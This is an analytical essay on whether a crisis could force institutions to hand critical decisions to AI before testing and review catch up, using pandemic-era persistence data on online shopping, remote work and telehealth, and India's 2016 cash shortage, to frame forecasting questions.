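# Could a sudden shock push AI into critical roles faster than oversight can adapt?

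## What the question asks and how to make it answerable

When a sudden event takes away an institution's staff or its normal way of working, managers tend to use a tool they already have and postpone the checks they would otherwise have run first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, clinics moved appointments to video calls and employers sent office staff home, often within weeks, and the lasting rules came later. Some of these changes stayed and some mostly faded. Another such event could lead institutions to use artificial intelligence (AI) in tasks where mistakes cause serious harm before anyone can catch those mistakes.

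The table uses an invented benefits agency to illustrate the terms that a forecast needs. A recession doubles the agency's applications in the same quarter that a budget cut removes a third of its caseworkers, leaving it with 20,000 claims a month to decide. The agency already pays for an AI system that summarises files. Its director lets the system decide the simpler claims and postpones the planned accuracy test until autumn. The director may well doubt that the system is ready, but the remaining staff cannot clear the queue.

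| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | A sudden event that removes the usual way of doing a task or sharply raises the need for it | Applications double while a third of the caseworkers leave |
| Forced adoption | Taking up a technology because the usual alternative has become unavailable or unaffordable | The director gives simple claims to the AI system because no caseworker is free |
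| Critical role | A task in which an error can cost someone life, health, liberty, income or an essential service | Deciding whether a disabled applicant has an income this month |
| Oversight | The testing, human review, audit, appeal routes and legal rules that catch and correct a system's errors | A caseworker rereads a sample of refusals, and applicants can appeal |
| Pre-shock trend | The path that use was already following, extended forward as the comparison for what happened | AI decided 10% of claims before the shock and was on course for 12% |
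| Jump | The peak level of use after a shock minus the level expected without it | Use peaks at 52% against an expected 12%, a jump of 40 percentage points |
| Persistence ratio | The share of the jump that remains at a stated later date | A year after the peak, use is 36% against an expected 16%, so 20 of the 40 points remain and the ratio is 0.5 |
| Oversight lag | The time from a jump in use until testing, review and rules fit the new level of use | The agency needs 18 months to test the system and hire enough reviewers |
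| Oversight gap | The AI decisions made during the oversight lag that go beyond what reviewers and rules can cover | AI decides 10,400 claims a month and reviewers can cover 4,000, which leaves 6,400 a month |
| Waiver | A formal permission to skip a requirement, usually for a limited time | A minister suspends for 90 days the rule that a caseworker signs every refusal |
| Fallback capacity | The trained people, procedures and equipment needed to do a task again without AI | The agency keeps its former caseworkers on a recall list |

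### Three estimates inside one question

A forecaster has to estimate how fast and how far AI use rises, how much of the increase lasts, and how long oversight takes to adapt. Knowing only the speed of the rise, which gets most of the attention, does little to answer the question.

If use at the agency stays at its peak for the whole 18-month lag and nobody hires more reviewers, the oversight gap is 18 times 6,400, or 115,200 decisions. If the caseworkers come back after two months and use returns to 12% of claims, the gap is 12,800 decisions, which the reviewers could clear in eight months with about 1,600 spare checks a month. The gap is also 12,800 if use stays at 52% but the agency raises its review capacity to 10,400 a month within two months. A fast jump therefore does little lasting harm if it reverses quickly or if review capacity can grow as fast as use.

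This arithmetic has limits. The agency can pay a wrongly refused applicant later, but a hospital cannot treat a patient who has died, so even a two-month gap is serious in some fields. An unchecked decision may also still be right, and the fair comparison during a shock is between unchecked decisions and leaving applicants in the queue, where they also lose income.

### Questions that someone could score

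In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement between AI forecasters to differences in what they are forecasting. The report distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in working products and routines, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Forced adoption concerns deployment, so tests of what a model can do cannot show whether it will happen.

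Questions that are easy to score often still end up measuring capability. The forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions, and its forecasters put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 95%. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that this definition is so diluted that it is nearly useless for judging AI's effects. They also warn about counting users. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use made up 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A threshold should therefore count decisions or hours wherever the records allow.

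The following questions each target one of the three estimates.

1. Government, for the jump. Within 12 months of a declared national emergency, will the national benefits agency let AI decide more than 30% of claims in any calendar month without prior human review? Source: the agency's case records, from its auditor or through a freedom-of-information request.
2. Paid work, for persistence. Two years after the start of a recession, will the share of firms that use AI in place of paid staff or contractors stand at least 10 percentage points above its pre-shock trend? Source: the national statistical office's business survey, provided it asked the same question before the recession.
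3. Health care, for the oversight lag. If a regulator waives clinicians' approval of AI treatment decisions during a declared health emergency, will it publish error rates from actual use for at least half of the systems concerned within 12 months of the waiver? Source: the regulator's public register.

Small choices of wording can decide the answer. "Prior human review" might mean that an employee opens the file and can change the result before the notice goes out. Without a definition like this, a supervisor who approves 500 claims with one click would count as having reviewed them all. The forecaster also has to confirm beforehand that the source needed to resolve the question will exist. If the agency does not log which claims the AI decided, nobody can resolve the government question.

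Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, because a decision-maker can't tell from an unconditional probability whether any action would change it. The same form works for a shock. Each question above counts only if the emergency happens, and it can be paired with a question about the same threshold over a period without an emergency. The difference between the two probabilities is the forecaster's estimate of how much the shock adds to the probability.

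An advantage of a numerical forecast is that it can quickly be shown to be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited a January forecast of the length of software tasks that the best model would complete about half the time by the end of 2026. Task length means the time a human expert would need. The forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. By then the measure was also becoming unreliable, since the test had nearly run out of hard tasks and the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

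### The case for slow diffusion

Anyone answering such questions starts with a general expectation about how fast AI spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the best-known statement of the view that it spreads slowly. The essay distinguishes invention (new AI methods) from innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process through which use grows). A free product can become available to everyone overnight, but people still need time to change their habits and learn its risks, and organisations may have to change their structure.

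Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption further in high-stakes fields. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its score partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Regulators enforce caution about such systems, and Sarma and colleagues add that liability, the work of reorganisation and public opposition also slow adoption.

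The historical parallel is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, dynamos had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The two have kept this position despite recent gains in AI. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that speeds up its own improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accepted that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but still expected the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society changes. They also criticised people who treat existing procedures as fixed, and called for serious reform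 of institutions. The slow view has some support from daily life, where AI's effect was still negligible in September, according to Lambert (2026) in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*

### The case for rapid diffusion

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a direct reply from a group that expects AI to advance much faster. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the slow view is based on the most cautious ones. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures date from 2025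 or earlier, and the group expected them only to rise.

Looking further ahead, Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI systems with human-level abilities should spread through firms faster than new staff do. Firms hire people all the time, even though new employees are slow to train and hard to judge in advance. Such a system could read a company's files in minutes, and the company could run more copies of one it had already vetted. Patel concluded that slow uptake at the end of 2025 was a sign of missing capability, and dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse.

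Much of the evidence for the rapid and slow views measures different things. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for red flags still signs the plan. AI has entered a critical role as an adviser, with no formal test and perhaps no record, while the hospital's official procedure is unchanged. The evidence is stronger for the rapid view on advice of this kind, and for the slow view on handing over the decision itself. If official figures miss the informal use, the pre-shock trend will look too low, and part of any later jump will be existing use that is being recorded for the first time.

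### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Patel's argument depends on AI capability, which has since advanced. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser, files and code. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation non-profit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that agents' capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Models' judgement lags behind their other capabilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

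Tests on office work had similar results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave models the regular tasks of their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. In November, Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to both, and none met the standard for an employee. Mollick (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026) called the newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and noted that its gaps are no longer simple errors.

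The systems are good enough to look like a reasonable stand-in to an institution short of staff, but their work still needs checking, and the errors that remain are probably harder for a hurried reviewer to spot.

### What a shock changes

A shock weakens some of the constraints in the slow argument more than others. A government can suspend a legal requirement in a day, and a legislature can shield hospitals or agencies from liability during an emergency. Reorganisation takes longer, although a shock can speed it up by destroying the old routine. The software's reliability does not change. A waiver might have put Epic's sepsis tool into more hospitals sooner, with the same fault. This makes the slow view less reassuring than it first appears, because if rules and testing keep unreliable systems out of critical roles, suspending them lets those systems in.

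A shock also changes what managers compare AI with. In normal times, a hospital can compare an AI system with its own staff, and wait to adopt it if the staff do better. Once the staff have gone, the alternative to AI is a longer queue or no service.

On the rapid view, a shock should increase AI use least where people already consult chatbots on their own initiative, because there is less room for growth. It would mainly affect cautious institutions, where it could turn employees' private use of chatbots into official procedure. Many employees would already know how to use the tools. Patel's comparison with hiring is also stronger in this case, since the institution would otherwise have to recruit and train people during an emergency.

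Some shocks would instead reduce the use of AI. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, list pandemics, natural disasters and wars among the outside influences on the spread of technology, but their mathematical model shows how overinvestment can produce booms and busts. A collapse in AI investment, or a cyberattack on a large provider, could take AI away from institutions that depend on it, and they would then need their fallback capacity at short notice.

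The two views also imply different outcomes after the emergency. AI use should fall back when the waivers expire if regulation and liability were the main obstacles, but much of the new use should stay if the main obstacle was that cautious institutions had never tried the tools. The pandemic offers a partial test, because researchers tracked several forced changes for years after the restrictions ended.

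## Measuring how much of a forced change lasts

Of the changes that the pandemic forced, online shopping, remote work and telehealth (medical appointments by video or telephone) have some of the best records. One formula makes them comparable:

persistence ratio = (later level − expected level) ÷ (peak level − expected level)

Each expected level is for the same date as the figure it is subtracted from, so the later expected level is often higher than the one at the peak. A ratio of 1 means the whole jump remains, 0 means use is back where it would have been without the shock, and a negative ratio means use has dropped below that level.

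### Choosing the expected level

Nobody can observe the level expected without the shock, because the shock happened. A forecaster can estimate it by assuming the last pre-shock figure would have stayed the same, or by extending the pre-shock trend. Under the first assumption, all later growth counts as an effect of the shock, including growth that would have happened anyway.

The invented benefits agency had a ratio of 0.5 when measured against its trend. The ratio is higher when measured against a flat baseline of 10%, the share of claims that AI decided before the recession. That share peaked at 52% and was 36% a year later, which gives a ratio of (36 − 10) ÷ (52 − 10), or 0.62.

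The flat figure causes little error if use was barely changing before the shock, and it may be the only option where records go back just a year. But if use was growing quickly, the flat figure misleads, and the error increases every year as ordinary growth accumulates. The trend, however, assumes that growth would have continued at its old pace, which also becomes less certain with time.

### Online shopping

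*Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022; revised and extended in October 2023) is one of the broadest international comparisons. It uses payments on the Mastercard network in 47 economies from January 2018 to April 2023. It counts a payment as online if the card was not physically present, so the figures include telephone and mail orders. For each economy, it fits a straight line to the monthly online share in 2018 and 2019, extends that line, and measures how far the actual share departed from it.

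Weighted by spending, the global online share was 3.1 percentage points above trend at the peak and 0.6 points above it in April 2023, so about one fifth (0.19) of the jump lasted.

The raw shares in the same paper suggest that much more of the change lasted. Online payments made up 35.9% of card spending in 2019, 46.4% at the peak and 43.9% in April 2023. Measured against a flat 2019 level, the ratio of the remaining rise to the peak rise is 0.76. But the trend alone accounted for about 7.4 of the 8 points gained since 2019.

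The economists had met the same problem with earlier data. *Pandemic's E-commerce Surge Proves Less Persistent, More Varied* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022) put the online share of total spending at 10.3% in 2019, 14.9% at the peak and 12.2% in 2021. Those three percentages alone suggest that 41% of the surge lasted, since (12.2 − 10.3) ÷ (14.9 − 10.3) = 0.41. But the share was 4.3 points above trend at the peak and only 0.3 or 0.6 points above it by the end (the post gives both figures), so measured against trend, between 7% and 14% of the surge lasted.

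The one-fifth estimate is probably a little high. Alcedo and colleagues define each economy's peak as the month with the most new COVID cases, which in most of them fell in early 2022. But in the United States, the online share of retail spending was highest shortly after the pandemic began. If other economies followed the same pattern, the real jump was larger than 3.1 points and a smaller share of it lasted. The global figure also covers wide differences between economies. In April 2023, online shares were still far above trend in Bahrain, Croatia and Slovenia, and well below it in Costa Rica and Malaysia.

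Most of the 26 sectors in the study returned to trend or fell below it. The largest remaining gains were in car rental, clothing stores, drug stores, electrical appliances and travel agencies, and health care had a smaller one. The table compares five sectors. Its last column is approximate because it assumes that each sector's trend at the peak lay between the 2019 average and the trend value for April 2023.

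| Sector | Online share, 2019 | Peak | April 2023 | Distance from trend, April 2023 | Ratio, flat 2019 level | Ratio, trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug stores | 10.3% | 19.4% | 16.8% | +5.4 points | 0.71 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Clothing stores | 22.7% | 78.0% | 35.1% | +5.7 points | 0.23 | about 0.1 |
| Health care | 34.4% | 58.0% | 40.6% | +1.2 points | 0.26 | about 0.06 |
| Restaurants and bars | 7.3% | 32.6% | 16.3% | −0.2 points | 0.36 | about 0 |
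| Hotels | 38.7% | 58.1% | 52.7% | −9.7 points | 0.72 | nothing left |

Clothing stores and drug stores ended almost equally far above trend, but clothing stores kept only a tenth of a jump of about 50 points, while drug stores kept most of a small jump. The result for hotels depends heavily on the trend assumed. Against a flat trend, they kept nearly three quarters of their gain, but their online payments were almost 10 points below the extended trend line. That line climbs from 38.7% to over 62% in less than four years, and hotels might well have fallen short of it without any pandemic.

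Official US figures allow the same calculation over a longer period. *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the quarterly share from late 1999 to the first quarter of 2026. A straight line through the 2018 and 2019 quarters rises by about one percentage point a year. The next table compares later quarters with that line and with the 2019 average of 10.6%.

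| Quarter | Actual online share | Share expected on trend | Ratio, trend | Ratio, flat 2019 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 (peak) | 16.3% | 11.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 2021 | 14.6% | 12.4% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Q2 2022 | 14.2% | 13.4% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Q2 2023 | 15.3% | 14.4% | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Q2 2024 | 16.1% | 15.4% | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Q2 2025 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Q1 2026 | 16.9% | 17.1% | −0.03 | 1.10 |

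In the second quarter of 2023 the trend ratio is 0.19, the same as the global estimate from card payments for April 2023. The agreement is partly luck, since the two sources cover different purchases and define the peak differently. The flat ratio climbs from 2022 onwards and passes 1 in the second half of 2025. Taken literally, that would mean the pandemic affected shopping more five years later than it did in the spring of 2020.

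A forecaster cannot simply add the most recent figures to this series, because the Census Bureau has revised its estimates. *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), from the Census Bureau, put the online share of retail sales at 17.1% for the second quarter of 2026, with a notice that revised estimates would follow in November. After the revision, the share was nearly 18% in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Part of that rise may come from the revision, so extending the table would also require the revised figures for 2018 to 2020.

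### Remote work

Remote work kept a larger share of its jump than online shopping did. The main source is the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which economists have run online every month since May 2020. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* that Americans worked about 26% of their paid days at home in July 2026.

The office-software company Archie summarises the same group's earlier figures as 5% to 7% of paid days in 2019 and roughly 60% during the 2020 lockdowns. If the expected level stayed flat at 7%, the ratio is (26 − 7) ÷ (60 − 7), or 0.36. The uncertainty in the older figures changes the ratio only slightly. A 2019 level of 5% would raise it to 0.38, and using the investment-research firm Zacks's peak of 61.6%, from around May 2020, would lower it to 0.35.

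The economists count full days of at least six hours, asking respondents whether they worked a full day on each day of the previous week and where. The sample covers US residents aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year. The economists discard people who rush through the questionnaire, about 16% of the sample, and reweight the rest to match the workforce by age, sex, education and earnings. People who never use a computer or smartphone are missing, and the sample may still lean towards those comfortable with technology, so 26% could be somewhat too high.

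The ratio also combines figures measured in three different ways. The 2019 level comes from the American Time Use Survey, in which people keep a diary of a single day. Until November 2020, the economists asked whether people were currently working at home, working on business premises or not working, and calculated the share of workers at home. Someone who split the week had to pick one answer. They now count days, so someone who works at home two days a week adds two home days out of five. Having to pick one answer probably made little difference at the peak, when many offices were shut. WFH Research's *WFHResearch updates February2026* (2026), an earlier edition of the same slides, used a different pre-pandemic baseline, taken from diaries for 2017 and 2018.

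Single months are noisy. The monthly series *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026), available through FRED, fell from 27.3% in December 2025 to 24.5% in January 2026, then rose to 26.9% in March. Those swings alone would move the ratio between 0.33 and 0.38, so an average over several months is safer for a forecasting question with a narrow threshold.

The choice of expected level affects the ratio less for remote work than for shopping. Barrero and colleagues say the lasting increase equals almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth. A rise of 19 points over 40 years is about half a point a year, which would have brought remote work to roughly 10% of days by 2026. Against that trend, the ratio is about 0.30.

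A quarter of days are worked at home, but 38% of full-time employees worked at home for at least part of the week in the year to August 2026. Of all full-time employees, 12% worked only at home, 26% split their week and 62% worked only on site. People with a graduate degree worked 32.7% of their full days at home in 2026, compared with 19.1% for those with no more than a high-school education.

### Telehealth

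The ratio for telehealth can be low or fairly high, depending on whether a forecaster counts visits or patients. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, paid for telehealth only in limited circumstances before March 2020. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 40% of outpatient visits under Medicare were by video or telephone early in the pandemic. Telehealth's share has since settled at about 5%. With an expected level close to zero, the ratio for visits is at most 5 ÷ 40, or about 0.12.

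Records from primary care show a similar level. *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized* (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) covers 411 million primary care visits recorded by health systems that use Epic's software. Telehealth's share of these visits fell from just over 8% in July 2022 to between 6% and 7% by mid-2023, and was just under 6% in October 2025. The data begin two years after the peak, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio, but they indicate that the decline had nearly stopped.

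Telehealth remains more common in mental health care than in primary care. University of Michigan's *With telehealth coverage on the brink, study shows it hasn’t driven up* (2026) reports that telehealth makes up 44% of behavioural health visits in traditional Medicare and 9% of primary care visits, based on data that run to June 2024. Traditional Medicare is the part of the programme in which the government pays providers directly, and it covers about half of all beneficiaries. The primary care figure is higher than Epic's. Age is unlikely to explain the difference, since Bartelt and colleagues found less telehealth among the oldest adults than among people of working age. The two sources may define primary care or telehealth differently.

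Telehealth can account for 44% of mental health visits but only 5% of all visits because mental health visits are a small part of the total. Suppose they make up 5 of every 100 visits. If 44% of those take place by telehealth, they contribute 2.2 visits, and telehealth needs only about 3% of the other 95 to bring the total to 5. A forecaster who applied the overall average to psychiatry would wrongly expect almost all its patients to have returned to in-person visits, and one who generalised from psychiatry would greatly overestimate telehealth in surgery. Average AI use across a hospital could likewise be low even if one department kept using it for nearly half of its decisions after the others had stopped.

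Counting patients instead of visits gives a ratio about four times as high. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, covers everyone in traditional Medicare who received a service that could have been delivered by telehealth. In 2020, 48% of them used telehealth at least once. The share fell to 34% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 23% in 2025. With an expected level near zero, the ratio is 0.48 (23/48).

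A difference of this size can arise in a simple example with ten patients who each see a doctor ten times a year. At the peak, every patient has four of the ten appointments by video, so telehealth makes up 40% of visits and reaches 100% of patients. Later, five of the patients have one video appointment each, so telehealth makes up 5% of visits and reaches 50% of patients. The ratio of later use to peak use is 0.125 for visits and 0.5 for patients. Many people kept telehealth as an occasional option after it had stopped being their usual way to see a doctor.

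A longer measurement period also catches more occasional users. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 15% of traditional Medicare beneficiaries had a telehealth visit in the first half of 2025, compared with the agency's 23% for the whole year. Part of that difference arises because they divided by all beneficiaries with both hospital and medical cover, including people who saw no doctor. The peak of 40% of visits covers a few months, while the peak of 48% of patients covers all of 2020, including the weeks before the pandemic.

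The right unit for measuring AI use depends on what the forecast is for. Reviewers check decisions, so an estimate of the oversight gap needs to count decisions made with AI, much as telehealth studies count visits. For training, the number of users matters more, because everyone who uses a tool even occasionally has to know how it fails. In the first half of 2025, about 30% of clinicians who saw Medicare patients provided at least one telehealth visit, although telehealth made up only about 5% of visits. A hospital that based its training plans on the 5% figure would train far too few people.

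### The ratios side by side

The table includes the expected level and the denominator for each ratio, because none of the ratios means much without them.

| Change | Share of what | Expected level | Peak | Later level | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, 47 economies | Mastercard spending | 2018–19 trend | 3.1 points above trend, mostly early 2022 | 0.6 points above trend, April 2023 | 0.19 | Alcedo and colleagues |
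| Online shopping, 47 economies | Mastercard spending | 35.9%, flat from 2019 | 46.4%, mostly early 2022 | 43.9%, April 2023 | 0.76 | Alcedo and colleagues |
| Online shopping, earlier data | Total spending | 10.3%, flat from 2019 | 14.9%, pandemic peak | 12.2%, 2021 | 0.41 | Alcedo and colleagues |
| Online shopping, United States | Retail sales | 2018–19 trend | 16.3%, Q2 2020 | 16.9%, Q1 2026 | about 0 | FRED |
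| Remote work, United States | Full paid days | 7%, flat from 2019 | about 60%, spring 2020 | about 26%, July 2026 | 0.36 | Barrero and colleagues, Archie |
| Telehealth, visits | Medicare outpatient visits | near 0 | over 40%, spring 2020 | about 5%, 2025 | at most 0.12 | Mehrotra and colleagues |
| Telehealth, patients | Traditional Medicare patients who used eligible services | near 0 | 48%, 2020 | 23%, 2025 | 0.48 | CMS |

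Remote work probably lasted better than online shopping, since its ratio is still near 0.30 six years after the peak, even when measured against a trend. Telehealth's ranking depends entirely on the unit of measurement. All three changes came from a single pandemic and were measured mainly in one country, so they give forecasters a range to consider but not a standard figure for AI.

### Errors that change the answer

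The most common mistake is probably measuring too early. The trend ratio for US online shopping was 0.45 one year after the peak and 0.16 after two years. In March 2022, using data through September 2021, Alcedo and colleagues listed restaurants and department stores among the sectors with more persistent gains, and named Brazil as a country where online shopping remained above trend. By April 2023, both sectors had dropped slightly below trend, and Brazil was also below trend.

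Remote work declined for longer among some groups than the overall figure suggests. People with graduate degrees worked 43.6% of their full days at home in 2021 and 36.0% in 2023, and their share has since fallen by another three percentage points. For people with a high-school education or less, the rate has stayed close to 20% since 2022. In all three cases, most of the decline had happened by about three years after the peak. A ratio from the first year should therefore have a wide margin of error, and a forecasting question about persistence should resolve at least two years after the shock.

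The ratio also depends on the rules in force when it is measured. When Medicare's expanded telehealth coverage lapsed in October 2025, telehealth's share of visits among patients in traditional Medicare dropped by 24% in the first 17 days, according to Mehrotra and colleagues. A ratio from that month would partly reflect doctors' doubts about whether Medicare would pay them.

AI's share of decisions can also rise because the total number of decisions falls. Early in the pandemic, Brazilians spent less online than before, but their total spending fell further, so the online share rose. Similarly, if AI decides 1,000 of a benefits agency's 10,000 claims, and caseworkers then leave and the total drops to 5,000, AI's share doubles from 10% to 20% even though it still decides 1,000 claims. Anyone estimating reviewers' workload therefore needs the number of AI decisions as well as the percentage.

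A statistic can also leave out the activity that changed most. According to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), the US retail series excludes food services and online travel agencies. It therefore misses restaurants and bars, which had one of the largest jumps in the card data. AI statistics could similarly miss employees' private use of chatbots.

The flat ratio of 1.10 for US online shopping is misleading because it ignores the trend, but a poorly chosen trend can be just as misleading. Online shopping grew faster in 2019 than in 2018, so a line through only the four quarters of 2019 would put the expected share at about 16.9% in the second quarter of 2023. The actual share was 15.3%, which makes the ratio negative, as if the pandemic had slowed online shopping. A forecaster should calculate the ratio with at least two trend periods and report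 all the results if they disagree.

### Adoption pulled forward

The persistence ratio becomes hard to interpret when a technology was already growing fast. US online shopping was back on its trend by 2025, which gives a ratio of zero, and yet its share of sales was exactly as high as at the peak five years earlier. Growth had simply caught up with the jump. A clearer way to describe such a change is to say how much sooner use reached a given level than it otherwise would have. For a trend that follows a straight line:

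months pulled forward = (actual level − expected level) ÷ expected growth per month

In 2018–19, the share of US shopping done online grew by about 0.08 percentage points a month. At its peak, the share was 4.8 points above that trend, so the pandemic had pulled online shopping forward by about 60 months. A year later, the lead had shrunk to 27 months. It was down to 11 months by the second quarter of 2023 and gone by the second quarter of 2025.

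For remote work, the equivalent figure is the "almost 40 years" that Barrero and colleagues report. It is so large because remote work had been growing very slowly. When growth is that slow, a small change in the estimated rate would add or remove a decade, so the ratio is more informative.

AI use is more like online shopping in this respect. In the same survey, Barrero and colleagues found that the share of people using generative AI, both for work and outside it, has risen since December 2024. If researchers assume that use would have stayed at today's level without the next shock, they will attribute to the shock growth that was coming anyway.

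Measuring how far a shock pulls adoption forward in months is useful for planning, as a hypothetical hospital group shows. AI drafts 20% of the group's discharge summaries, and the share grows by two percentage points a month. Managers expect it to reach 56% in 18 months and plan to have enough reviewers by then. Six months later, an epidemic leaves many doctors unavailable, and the share jumps to 56% instead of the expected 32%. The shock has pulled adoption forward by 12 months. If the managers can't speed up hiring, the group will have too few reviewers for a year.

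A year after the peak, the trend reaches 56% and actual use is 60%. The ratio is 0.17 against the trend, which would suggest that little of the increase lasted, but 1.11 against the flat 20%, which would suggest that all of it did. Neither ratio measures the year of preparation that the hospitals lost. The number of months by which the shock brought adoption forward can be compared directly with the oversight lag, because both are lengths of time.

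The straight-line formula needs adjusting when growth is speeding up. If use doubles at regular intervals, the months pulled forward equal the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected use. With a doubling time of eight months, a shock that triples use pulls adoption forward by about 13 months. A straight line fitted to this kind of growth would put expected use too low and exaggerate the shock's effect. When use nears its ceiling and growth slows, the line would understate the effect because it keeps rising after adoption would have levelled off.

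## Judging whether a forced move to AI would last

Remote work in the United States kept about a third of its pandemic increase, while online shopping returned to its pre-pandemic trend. Whether either result applies to AI depends on why people keep using a technology once they no longer have to. Research on earlier shocks supports four explanations. Other people may have adopted the technology too, which makes it more useful. Users may have spent money on it or reorganised around it. They may have learned that it suits them better than what they had before. Or the old way may no longer be available because staff have left or lost their skills.

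### Coordination: India's cash shortage

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced that the country's two highest-value banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4% of the cash in circulation, and the central bank had printed few replacements because the plan was secret. Cash ran short for about two months and was back to normal by February. People could still spend the money in their bank accounts electronically during the shortage.

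*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) tracks shops' use of the leading digital wallet, a phone app for paying in stores. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small shops paid no fees. Transactions rose by more than 150% in the first week and did not fall back when cash became available again. Debit cards, by contrast, require a payment terminal and carry fees. Existing cardholders used them more, but the number of cards showed no clear rise.

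The economists explain the lasting increase with a model in which each shop compares two profits:

profit with cash = M

profit with the wallet = E + C × X

M is the level of cash trade, which equals 1 in normal times. E is what a shop earns with the wallet if no other shop uses it, X is the share of shops that use it, and C is how strongly each shop benefits when others use it. C can be positive because customers have more reason to install the app when more shops accept it, and those customers attract more shops. The economists estimate E at 0.974 and C at 0.062. In normal times, a shop therefore earns 2.6% less with the wallet than with cash if it is the only one using it, and 3.6% more if every shop uses it.

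The shock then works as follows.

1. The shortage cuts M by an estimated 21.5%, so the wallet pays better even for a shop with few fellow users.
2. Shops switch gradually, because each reconsiders its choice only about every six months.
3. Cash recovers while the number of wallet users grows.
4. If enough shops have joined by the time cash is back, the wallet still pays and the rest keep joining. Otherwise, shops drift back to cash.

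On these estimates, shops earn the same from either option in normal times when 42% of them use the wallet (0.026 ÷ 0.062). The tipping point can be lower, because shops in the model look ahead and may join early if they expect others to follow. If C is zero, there is no tipping point, and use fades after the shock, however large it was.

The model also predicts that the same shock can push a district with many existing users past the tipping point, because it starts close to it, while adoption in a district with few users falls back. As predicted, districts near cities where the wallet was already common responded more strongly, both during the shortage and after it. Districts with a worse shortage also continued to see more new shops adopt the wallet each month than other districts did, even after cash had returned. Sunk costs could explain why existing users stayed, but not why new ones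 kept joining. A forecaster can apply the same test to AI by counting the institutions that start using it after an emergency is over.

By the end of May 2017, the share of shops using the wallet had risen by about 6.5 percentage points. Crouzet and colleagues calculate that the rise would have been 3 points smaller without the benefit from other users, so they attribute about 45% of it to that benefit. This estimate depends on how long cash stayed unattractive, and falls to about 25% if shops' view of cash took 240 days to recover instead of 90.

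The length of the shock mattered more than its size. If cash had returned within a month, adoption would have risen by only about one point. A shock half as large that lasted twice as long, with the same total loss of cash, would have raised long-run adoption by about 20%. The economists' simulations show that such a shock would also have left slightly larger differences between districts, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points compared with 18.6, although they write in their introduction that the differences would have been smaller.

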